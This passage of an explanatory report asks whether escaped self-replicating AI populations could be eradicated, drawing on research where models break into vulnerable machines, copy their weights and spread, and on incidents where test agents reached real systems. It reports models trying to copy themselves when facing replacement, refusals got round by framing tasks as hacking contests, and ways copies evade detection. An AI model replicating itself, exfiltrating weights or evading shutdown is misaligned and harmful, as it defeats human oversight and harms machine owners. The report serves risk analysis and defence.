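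The researchers also let one chain run without restarting it. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was still working and could have continued.

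These tests removed several of the obstacles that a worm would face on the internet. Each target had no defences and one easily exploited flaw that the researchers had planted. The researchers also set up each machine in the long chain to point to the next victim, so the model never had to search for one. Every target had a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, which hardly any of the machines that Conficker infected could have matched.

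In a minority of successful runs, the agent, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website that hosts AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. A worm built on a public model therefore doesn't have to carry the weights, which are its largest part.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026 by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that can use machines too weak to run a language model. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built it around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On a weaker machine it installs only the agent software, which queries the model on another infected machine and acts on its answers.

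Guan and colleagues released the self-copying AI system 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. They write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but they got that figure by dividing the number of exploited machines by the number of identified vulnerabilities. The 23.1 exploited machines were 70% of the network.

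The longest line of copies in each run averaged about five generations, with a maximum of seven. The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of about a day and a half. It may have spread faster early on, because it was running out of machines towards the end.

The worm also read security advisories while it ran, which let it exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended. Patching one flaw was enough against Conficker A, but it would protect a machine from this worm only if the model could find no other weakness there. The worm still needed a weakness, and the researchers had seeded the network with common ones.

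People had also supplied much of the worm's skill. Its harness split an attack into phases, kept a record of discoveries and gave the model technical guidance when needed. Guan and colleagues argue that this made up for the small model's lack of specialist knowledge. They have withheld the most important parts of the harness from the public version so that criminals can't use them, and the university is setting up a way for vetted researchers to request access. The precaution is sensible, but other researchers can't repeat the experiment until they have access. The worm had no means of hiding and had built-in features to limit its spread, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long such a worm would last against defenders.

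### Small models on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at the opposite end of the hardware range. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they studied whether a model could spread across badly secured household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They tested the parts of the process separately, with different models, and never tested the whole process on real devices.

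The first part was getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, set up inference on eight of nine types of machine. They ranged from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to server processors and one of Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A model that adapts its own installation could move to more kinds of host than a Windows worm like Conficker, provided it could also break into them.

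The researchers then ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had between one and four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model on its own. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent that needed to write 100,000 tokens to find, enter and set up its next host would spend about three days just writing them. All 15 boxes would also have to stay switched on and connected, unless the software could replace the missing ones.

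Smaller models need fewer devices to run but make more mistakes. When Qwen3.5-9B could pass notes from one generation of copies to the next, its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to volny.centrum.cz. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the earlier copies' notes. Conficker's copies could not improve this way.

volny.centrum.cz also reports how long the set-up took: 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. If every copy makes one new copy in that time, the population doubles every one to two days with the smaller model and every three to six days with the larger. Finding and entering the next device would add to this. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days, whereas Blaster's infections doubled every nine minutes at first.

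### The trial on eight emulated devices

Only one part of the Anthropic work tested the whole sequence. The researchers rented eight cloud machines, ran software on each that imitates an Android device, and left a debugging port open on each without a password. They then started an agent on this network and told it to spread.

The agent used GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It completed the sequence on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven machines in the other. The emulated devices could not have run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each machine it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth of its size. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. According to Tom's Hardware, these models could ask a larger model for help but failed to make useful requests.

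The installed models therefore did not do the copying. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would have stopped the spread at once, much as blocking a control server stops an old-fashioned botnet from receiving orders. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also reports that the researchers had removed some security steps.

Michael Bailey, a computer security researcher, criticised the work on similar grounds. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, an Engadget article (Bonifacic, 2026), he said that the exploit was trivial and that "self-replicating" was partly a misnomer. He is right about the term for the emulator trials, in which one model installed another. He is also right that the exploit was trivial, but this matters less than it seems to, because real devices have equally trivial weaknesses. Early in 2026, researchers at Synthient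 documented Kimwolf, a botnet that exploited similar TV boxes, some of which had left the factory with the same kind of port open. A worm that could enter only such devices would still have many targets.

### Will small models close the gap?

Zhou and Freeman write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps of copying themselves but make mistakes when they have to do all of them in order. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators might become possible soon afterwards.

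This extrapolation depends on progress continuing. Air and colleagues' results make that plausible, since Qwen3.6-35B produced working copies and its predecessor of the same size produced none. But a 30-billion-parameter model that matched GLM-5.2's skill would still take up about 15 gigabytes when compressed, so it would have to run across a group of TV boxes at roughly the speed of the Gemma test. Computers with a good GPU would be easier hosts, and Guan and colleagues' worm already uses them. If a self-copying AI appears, it may therefore spread first among those computers and use cheap devices mainly to reach them.

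The large number of cheap devices doesn't make up for their low computing power either. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but with the combined computing power of at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Palisade used two H100s to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which is about five weeks if the population doubles every two days and more than three months if it doubles every six. These times don't account for failed attempts or for owners who unplug their devices.

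A population of self-copying AIs, like that of any other worm, grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If an attempt succeeds 19% of the time, as with Qwen3.5-122B in the Palisade test, a copy needs an average of more than five attempts to replace itself. At 33% it needs about three. The experiments measured the success rate per attempt on targets that the researchers had made vulnerable, but not how many vulnerable machines a copy would find on the open internet or how many days it would have before the owner noticed. A model that kept a device busy for two days to set up a single copy would probably be easier to notice than Conficker was, though many people might think only that their TV box had become slow.

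All the main experiments also began with an instruction to spread, so they show what a person could do with such a system, not whether a model would start copying itself unprompted. Air and colleagues summarise some evidence on that question from staged tests. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

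### When laboratories' agents reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests at two companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had started those agents for the test, so their number does not show that any of them had copied itself.

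Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and extended the search to about 481 million records.

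No public account of these incidents seems to describe a model copying its weights to an outside machine or continuing to run there after the test. In the closest case, which Anadolu Agency reported in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The package was an ordinary program, not a copy of the model. Air and colleagues write that a Mythos model's earlier escape from a test environment also involved no transfer of weights.

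### Has anyone found a self-copying AI in the wild?

A self-sustaining AI population is a group of copies that spreads among other people's machines and replaces the copies it loses. As of the end of October 2026, nobody had publicly reported one outside a test. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge they have not demonstrated a replicator that spreads among real consumer devices in normal use.

The lack of reports fits the experiments, in which models small enough for ordinary devices could not complete the copying and the capable ones needed expensive hardware. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about systems built around a single GPU, such as the Toronto worm, because a criminal group with such a system would have no reason to announce it. A worm that made its own plans would not have to contact predictable domain names the way Conficker did, and nobody seems to run anything like the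 Conficker sinkholes for AI systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, at first treated autonomous replication as one of the triggers. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the list of triggers. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a model's ability to copy itself no longer determines whether the company can release the model.

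## Could an escaped AI population be fully eradicated?

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-copying AI population from the internet, so the best available guide is whether the causes that kept Conficker alive would also apply to one. Owners didn't notice the worm or couldn't patch their machines. Its copies kept running without their makers, and defenders had no right to enter the machines and delete the worm. Old copies restarted the infection, and few people had a strong reason to finish the clean-up. How much each cause would apply to an AI population depends mostly on the hardware it runs on.

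### Would owners notice?

Conficker used so little processing power that most owners of infected computers noticed nothing wrong, but a language model needs much more. Air and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen models on a data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and the largest on a pair that costs $5 to $8 an hour. An intruder that kept the cheaper GPU busy all day would use $24 to $48 of the owner's computing. The largest model's weights are also about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to download on a 100-megabit connection.

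Air and colleagues doubt that these signs would be enough. Their agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each machine differently, so a detector had no fixed pattern to look for. Companies that work with AI also routinely move files as large as the weights and run GPUs around the clock. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant.

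In ten days a copy could make 240 hour-long attempts. At the 19% success rate of Qwen3.5-122B, about 45 would succeed if the copy never ran out of vulnerable targets, and it would need only one success to keep the population from shrinking. But Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that a copy can reach and enter. The ten-day figure also covers intrusions of every kind, and a program that takes over a GPU should be easier to spot than a thief who quietly copies files.

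Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. A household TV box has no monitoring, and most people would put up with a slow one. Owners' inattention would therefore protect copies on cheap devices much better than copies on powerful servers, although the cheap hardware limits what an AI can do.

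### Devices that nobody patches

Some of the machines that stayed infected with Conficker were hard to update, such as computers attached to hospital equipment. Cheap internet-connected devices are even harder to secure, since some leave the factory with an open port and may never receive an update. Conficker depended on a 2008 flaw, weak passwords and Windows, so the number of machines it could infect fell as people replaced their computers. An AI system that looked for its own way in could also spread to devices released later.

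Michael Bailey, the worm researcher who criticised Anthropic's test, used Mirai to explain to Bonifacic how much this would change. Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that Bailey had studied, disrupted large parts of the internet in 2016. It already ran on many kinds of chip, but somebody had to at least recompile the malware for each new kind. An AI system might do that itself, though Bailey didn't think Anthropic had shown this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to shift costs between attackers and defenders without producing new kinds of attack.

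That shift in costs could determine whether eradication succeeds. Nobody adapted Conficker to newer computers after variant E, so it lost hosts as people replaced their machines. A population that could adapt without its makers would not have to lose hosts this way.

It is uncertain how much the copies could change. In Anthropic's test, they improved only through the notes they passed on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass on changes to their successors. Each has a "genome", a text that serves as both the training program and the training data for a new model. The next genome is sampled from the trained model, and sampling errors act as mutations. These models have about 1.2 million parameters, compared with nine billion for the model in Anthropic's test, and they run in a sealed environment with no network access. They show that inherited change is possible,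 but they are far from being a worm that improves in the wild.

Defenders might face several kinds of AI model even if no single model changed. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a swarm of different models on different hardware may be a more realistic worst case than one model. The same few tools could remove all five versions of Conficker. Against a mixed swarm, defenders would need a separate method for each kind of copy, and they could clear one kind without noticing that another remained.

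### Copies that need no controller

Cutting Conficker off from its makers left every copy running. An AI copy that carried its own weights would also keep running, since it needs nothing from outside once installed. Air and colleagues write that there would be "no single off switch" and that defenders would have to disable each copy.

Other designs depend on something that can be switched off. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, whose character and instructions consist of a few text files that an open-source program feeds to a language model. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, which is far easier than moving model weights, but it usually relies on a model that a company runs. If the company recognised the agents, it could stop them all at once by closing their accounts.

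*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that self-copying AI agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses. One reason to agree is that an agent could switch providers, use a stolen account or run on an open-weight model. Anthropic expects some future replicators to be good at stealing API keys, the passwords programs use to access a paid model.

The Toronto worm falls between these designs. Cleaning its GPU machines would leave the weaker ones unable to act, so defenders would have far fewer machines to find. But if even one GPU machine survived, the worm could use it to reactivate the weaker ones.

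### The right to enter the machines

Nobody had the legal authority to clean Conficker from millions of strangers' computers, and much the same legal limits would apply to an AI population on household devices. Later operations against Retadup and PlugX succeeded partly because those programs ran commands from whoever controlled their server. An AI copy might not accept commands from a server.

In a data centre the legal problem is smaller, because the cloud company owns the machine and can cut off a customer without breaking into anything. A few companies control a large share of the powerful GPUs available to rent, whereas Conficker's machines had millions of owners. Hardware expensive enough to run a strong model is therefore also the easiest for defenders to reach. The company would still have to recognise the intruder, and the customer might be a hospital or a bank with a hacked server.

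### Stored copies and published weights

Conficker often came back by accident, when somebody plugged in an infected USB drive. A drive with model weights on it would be less dangerous, because weights are only data and do nothing until software loads them. But restoring a backup of a whole server would restart any copy of the AI that had been set to start with the machine.

Deliberately restarting an AI population would be much easier than restarting Conficker. All the models that copied their own weights in the Palisade tests are publicly available, as are the programs that ran them. Anyone with a suitable GPU could start a new population with a prompt. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and Air and colleagues could often get around a refusal by calling the task a hacking competition or a safety test. The owner of a copy can also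 remove the safety training by training the model further.

Taking a model off Hugging Face would stop new downloads from the site, including by agents fetching the weights, but it wouldn't affect the copies already on other people's disks. An AI population built on such a model could therefore be restarted even after every running copy was removed. Emotet is a closer comparison than Conficker, because the police removed its copies but its makers still had what they needed to start again.

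Published weights also make it harder to define what would count as the last copy. Conficker has no legitimate use, so a defender who finds it on an office computer can delete it. Thousands of people use Qwen models for ordinary work, and their files may be identical to those of an escaped copy. A copy belongs to the escaped population if it runs and spreads without the permission of the machine's owner. Eradication would mean that no such copy was left, but nobody could confirm this by searching for the weights. Extinction would also require destroying the copies that people use for ordinary work.

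A closed model would leave fewer sources of new copies, because its developer doesn't publish the weights. The developer would still have its own copy, much as laboratories kept samples of smallpox, and whoever stole the weights could have stored them anywhere.

### Would people finish the clean-up?

Internet providers had little reason to spend money on removing Conficker once its makers had fallen silent, because the surviving copies did nothing new without orders. An AI population might keep choosing targets without orders. If somebody had told it to steal money, cutting off that person would not end the thefts, so the kind of containment that worked for Conficker would prevent much less harm.

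The same independence would give people more reason to act. A government that ignored a million idle worms would probably act against programs that were stealing from banks, and providers would have a clearer case for disconnecting customers. But Anthropic has suggested that a swarm of rogue agents could fight attempts to take it down and break into data centres to grow faster, The Indian Express reports. No test has shown agents doing this against real defenders.

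Defenders would probably become less motivated to remove copies as the population shrank. They would find the most active copies first, because those cause damage and use the most computing power. The remaining copies would run slowly on forgotten devices and do little that anyone could see. Removing each one would take more work and prevent less harm, which was roughly the situation with Conficker by 2010.

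Air and colleagues also cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By late 2025, it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, although the models' measured ability to do it had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. If models still don't attempt it spontaneously, a person will probably start the first escaped population, and could start another after a successful clean-up.

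### Why some people think it couldn't be shut down

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), an influential early paper from METR, judged that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down AI agents running on hidden clusters of computers. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed about how large such a population was likely to become. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

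The argument depends on the clusters being independent of each other. Police who raid a criminal's control server can often trace the machines that connected to it, and seizing the server disables those machines. If each cluster holds a complete copy of the AI and rarely contacts the others, shutting one down gives investigators no lead to the next.

Zhou and Freeman reach a similar view about cheap devices, where a replicator would also have no central point to turn off. They predict that agents will run on every kind of hardware, including some outside human control, but acknowledge that this prediction goes beyond their experiments.

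According to Futurism, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, who worked on the self-replication tests, told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. His group's results support only part of this claim, since nobody has shown that a model can find thousands of suitable machines by itself.

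### Why others expect it to fail

Critics quoted in The Indian Express argue that models are too large to move around efficiently and couldn't gather enough computing power to operate independently. Anthropic estimates that a botnet as large as Kimwolf would have the computing power of about 40 H100 GPUs, which supports the second point. But that limits what the population could do more than how long it could last. The slow copies would still be spread over an enormous number of devices, and someone would have to clean or scrap every one to eradicate them.

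Another objection is that a population renting its machines would have to earn the money to pay for them. A copy on the cheaper GPU would need roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and a thousand copies would need about $9 million to $17.5 million. Police may not be able to stop the online fraud that brings in such sums, but they can track the spending, because cloud companies keep records and can check who their customers are. A larger population would be easier to find because it would make more payments.

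Cryptocurrency partly answers this objection. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that pay for their own copies in Bitcoin. Each server rents space for its copy and gives it some starting money, but first checks that it will have enough left to keep running, which in the published settings means funds for 81 to 114 days. A GPU costs far more to rent than an ordinary server, so an AI copy would have to earn much more to do the same.

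Renting also makes a population fragile. Based on the seedbox figures, a server that had just reproduced would run out of money in less than four months if investigators cut off its income. Conficker never had this problem, because the owners of infected computers paid for the electricity. Copies on stolen machines would have the same advantage.

Governments might also respond to an outbreak by controlling the sale of powerful GPUs more strictly. The escaped copies would then be stuck on ageing hardware, as Conficker was stuck on old versions of Windows. This would work only as long as capable models need scarce hardware. Air and colleagues point out that capable models are getting smaller, and that the two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves can already run on the best consumer graphics cards. Whether hardware controls could end an outbreak therefore depends on whether they tighten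 faster than capable models shrink.

Defenders would also have more computing power than the escaped population. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, notes that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many devices, while defenders could use whole data centres. Defenders could use stronger models to find and repair flaws before an escaped copy found them. This would help most on maintained machines and little on devices such as a TV box whose manufacturer has gone out of business, where the last copies would probably be.

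Much of this disagreement is about size. Limited computing power, payment records and better-equipped defenders are good reasons to think governments could keep a population small, but some people who rely on these reasons accept that removing every copy would be difficult. People can also doubt that anyone could shut the population down completely without believing it would become large. Conficker's record is consistent with both views, since defenders limited the worm's harm within months but have not removed the last copy in almost 18 years.

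### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the government. He assumes the system can operate without people to maintain it. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His conclusions therefore apply to an extreme case. In a weaker outbreak, police, internet providers and cloud companies would have months to work on it, as they had with earlier botnets.

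Nuclear warheads exploding at high altitude would send out electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires and circuits. At the maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless, metal-sided building cuts the strength to a tenth, and data centres may be better protected than most buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

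Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

The attack could wreck the electricity and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse would also be especially poor at eradicating stored copies. Long cables pick up much more of it than short ones, and a device that is switched off may be less vulnerable, so a disconnected drive would be among the things most likely to survive.

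**Shutting down the internet** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Method | What it would take | Why some traffic could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that let networks find one another | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies, many of them outside the United States | An AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
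| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system | Control of the 12 organisations that run them, nine of them based in the United States | Stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

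Of these, Vermeer considers the root servers the most manageable target, because the three organisations that run them from outside the United States are in allied countries. But people need domain names much more than a capable AI would. Physical disconnection would do more. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But he thinks complete disconnection is impossible to achieve in a useful time, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 cables in use or planned.

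Vermeer writes that even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would have to organise the removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies were also trying to work without it.

An internet shutdown would stop some copies but not others. A model split across TV boxes in several homes would stop, because its parts could no longer exchange data. A copy that fitted on a single GPU would keep running and could still spread through the local network. Defenders would also lose tools like the disinfection server used against Retadup, which can clean only the machines that contact them. Old malware could become more dangerous too. Surviving copies of WannaCry, for example, could encrypt files again because they could no longer reach their kill switch.

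**AI against AI.** Vermeer's last option is to release software that fights the rogue AI on the machines it occupies. One version, which he calls digital vermin and credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. It would have to break into machines and adapt to new ones faster than the AI could remove it. Ideally it would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find and use the switch.

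The other version, a hunter/killer AI, would track down copies and delete them. It would need to beat an opponent that adapts and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, because limits that keep the hunter safe may also make it too weak to win. The computing power of the defenders' data centres might make up for that weakness.

Both ideas have the weaknesses of Welchia and other worms that cleaned machines. Vermeer also assumes that the rogue AI has not blocked new programs from its machines, although even Conficker blocked rival malware. And if the vermin worked but had no kill switch, defenders would have a second self-copying population to remove.

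Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet, with the pulse as a last resort, and he doubts that even this combination would be enough. He mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, because a coordinated response could use less damaging local and national measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

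### How would anyone know that it was gone?

Defenders used sinkholes to count Conficker infections, but copies of an AI system would not need a common meeting point. Cloud companies could look for unexplained GPU use, model hubs could examine their download records, and network operators could look for large transfers. Each would see only part of the population, and legitimate users produce the same signs.

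Decoy computers would also be less useful. About 300 monitored systems were enough to show that Slammer had probably left the public internet, but only because infected servers scanned so fast. An AI copy that contacted one random address an hour would make about 500 attempts in three weeks, with about a one in 28,000 chance of reaching any of 300 such systems. A copy that scanned quickly would be easier to detect, but one that picked its targets from a list might never contact a decoy.

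Investigators could try to estimate the number they had missed by comparing two independent lists, as biologists do when they catch, mark and release animals. If one method finds *n*₁ copies, another finds *n*₂, and *m* copies are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

Suppose each method finds 1,000 copies and 400 are on both lists. The estimated total is 2,500. The two lists contain 1,600 different copies, so about 900 remain undetected. The estimate assumes that every copy is equally likely to appear on each list. But both methods may miss copies behind strict firewalls, as Aben suspected of some Conficker infections. When only a few copies are left, the lists may not overlap, and then the formula gives no answer.

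Inspecting machines at random doesn't solve the problem either. If inspectors check *n* machines and find no copies, they can be 95% confident that the infected share is below about 3/*n*. If ten billion devices could host a copy, a clean sample of a million would still allow for up to about 30,000 infected ones. To have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining copy, inspectors would have to check 95% of the devices.

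The result would be much better if a working copy needed a data-centre GPU. There are far fewer of these, and most belong to organisations that keep records of their equipment, so governments might be able to check nearly all of them. The number of machines that could run a copy would therefore matter as much for proving that a population was gone as for stopping its growth.

A long period without detected activity is only weak evidence that an escaped AI population has been eradicated. The eradication of smallpox was easier to certify, because infected people develop a visible rash and the virus can't stay hidden in them for years before spreading. An AI copy could remain inactive on a disk or in a backup for as long as the hardware lasted, and an operator could restart it at any time. Defenders who believed they had removed the last copy would have to decide how long to keep searching.
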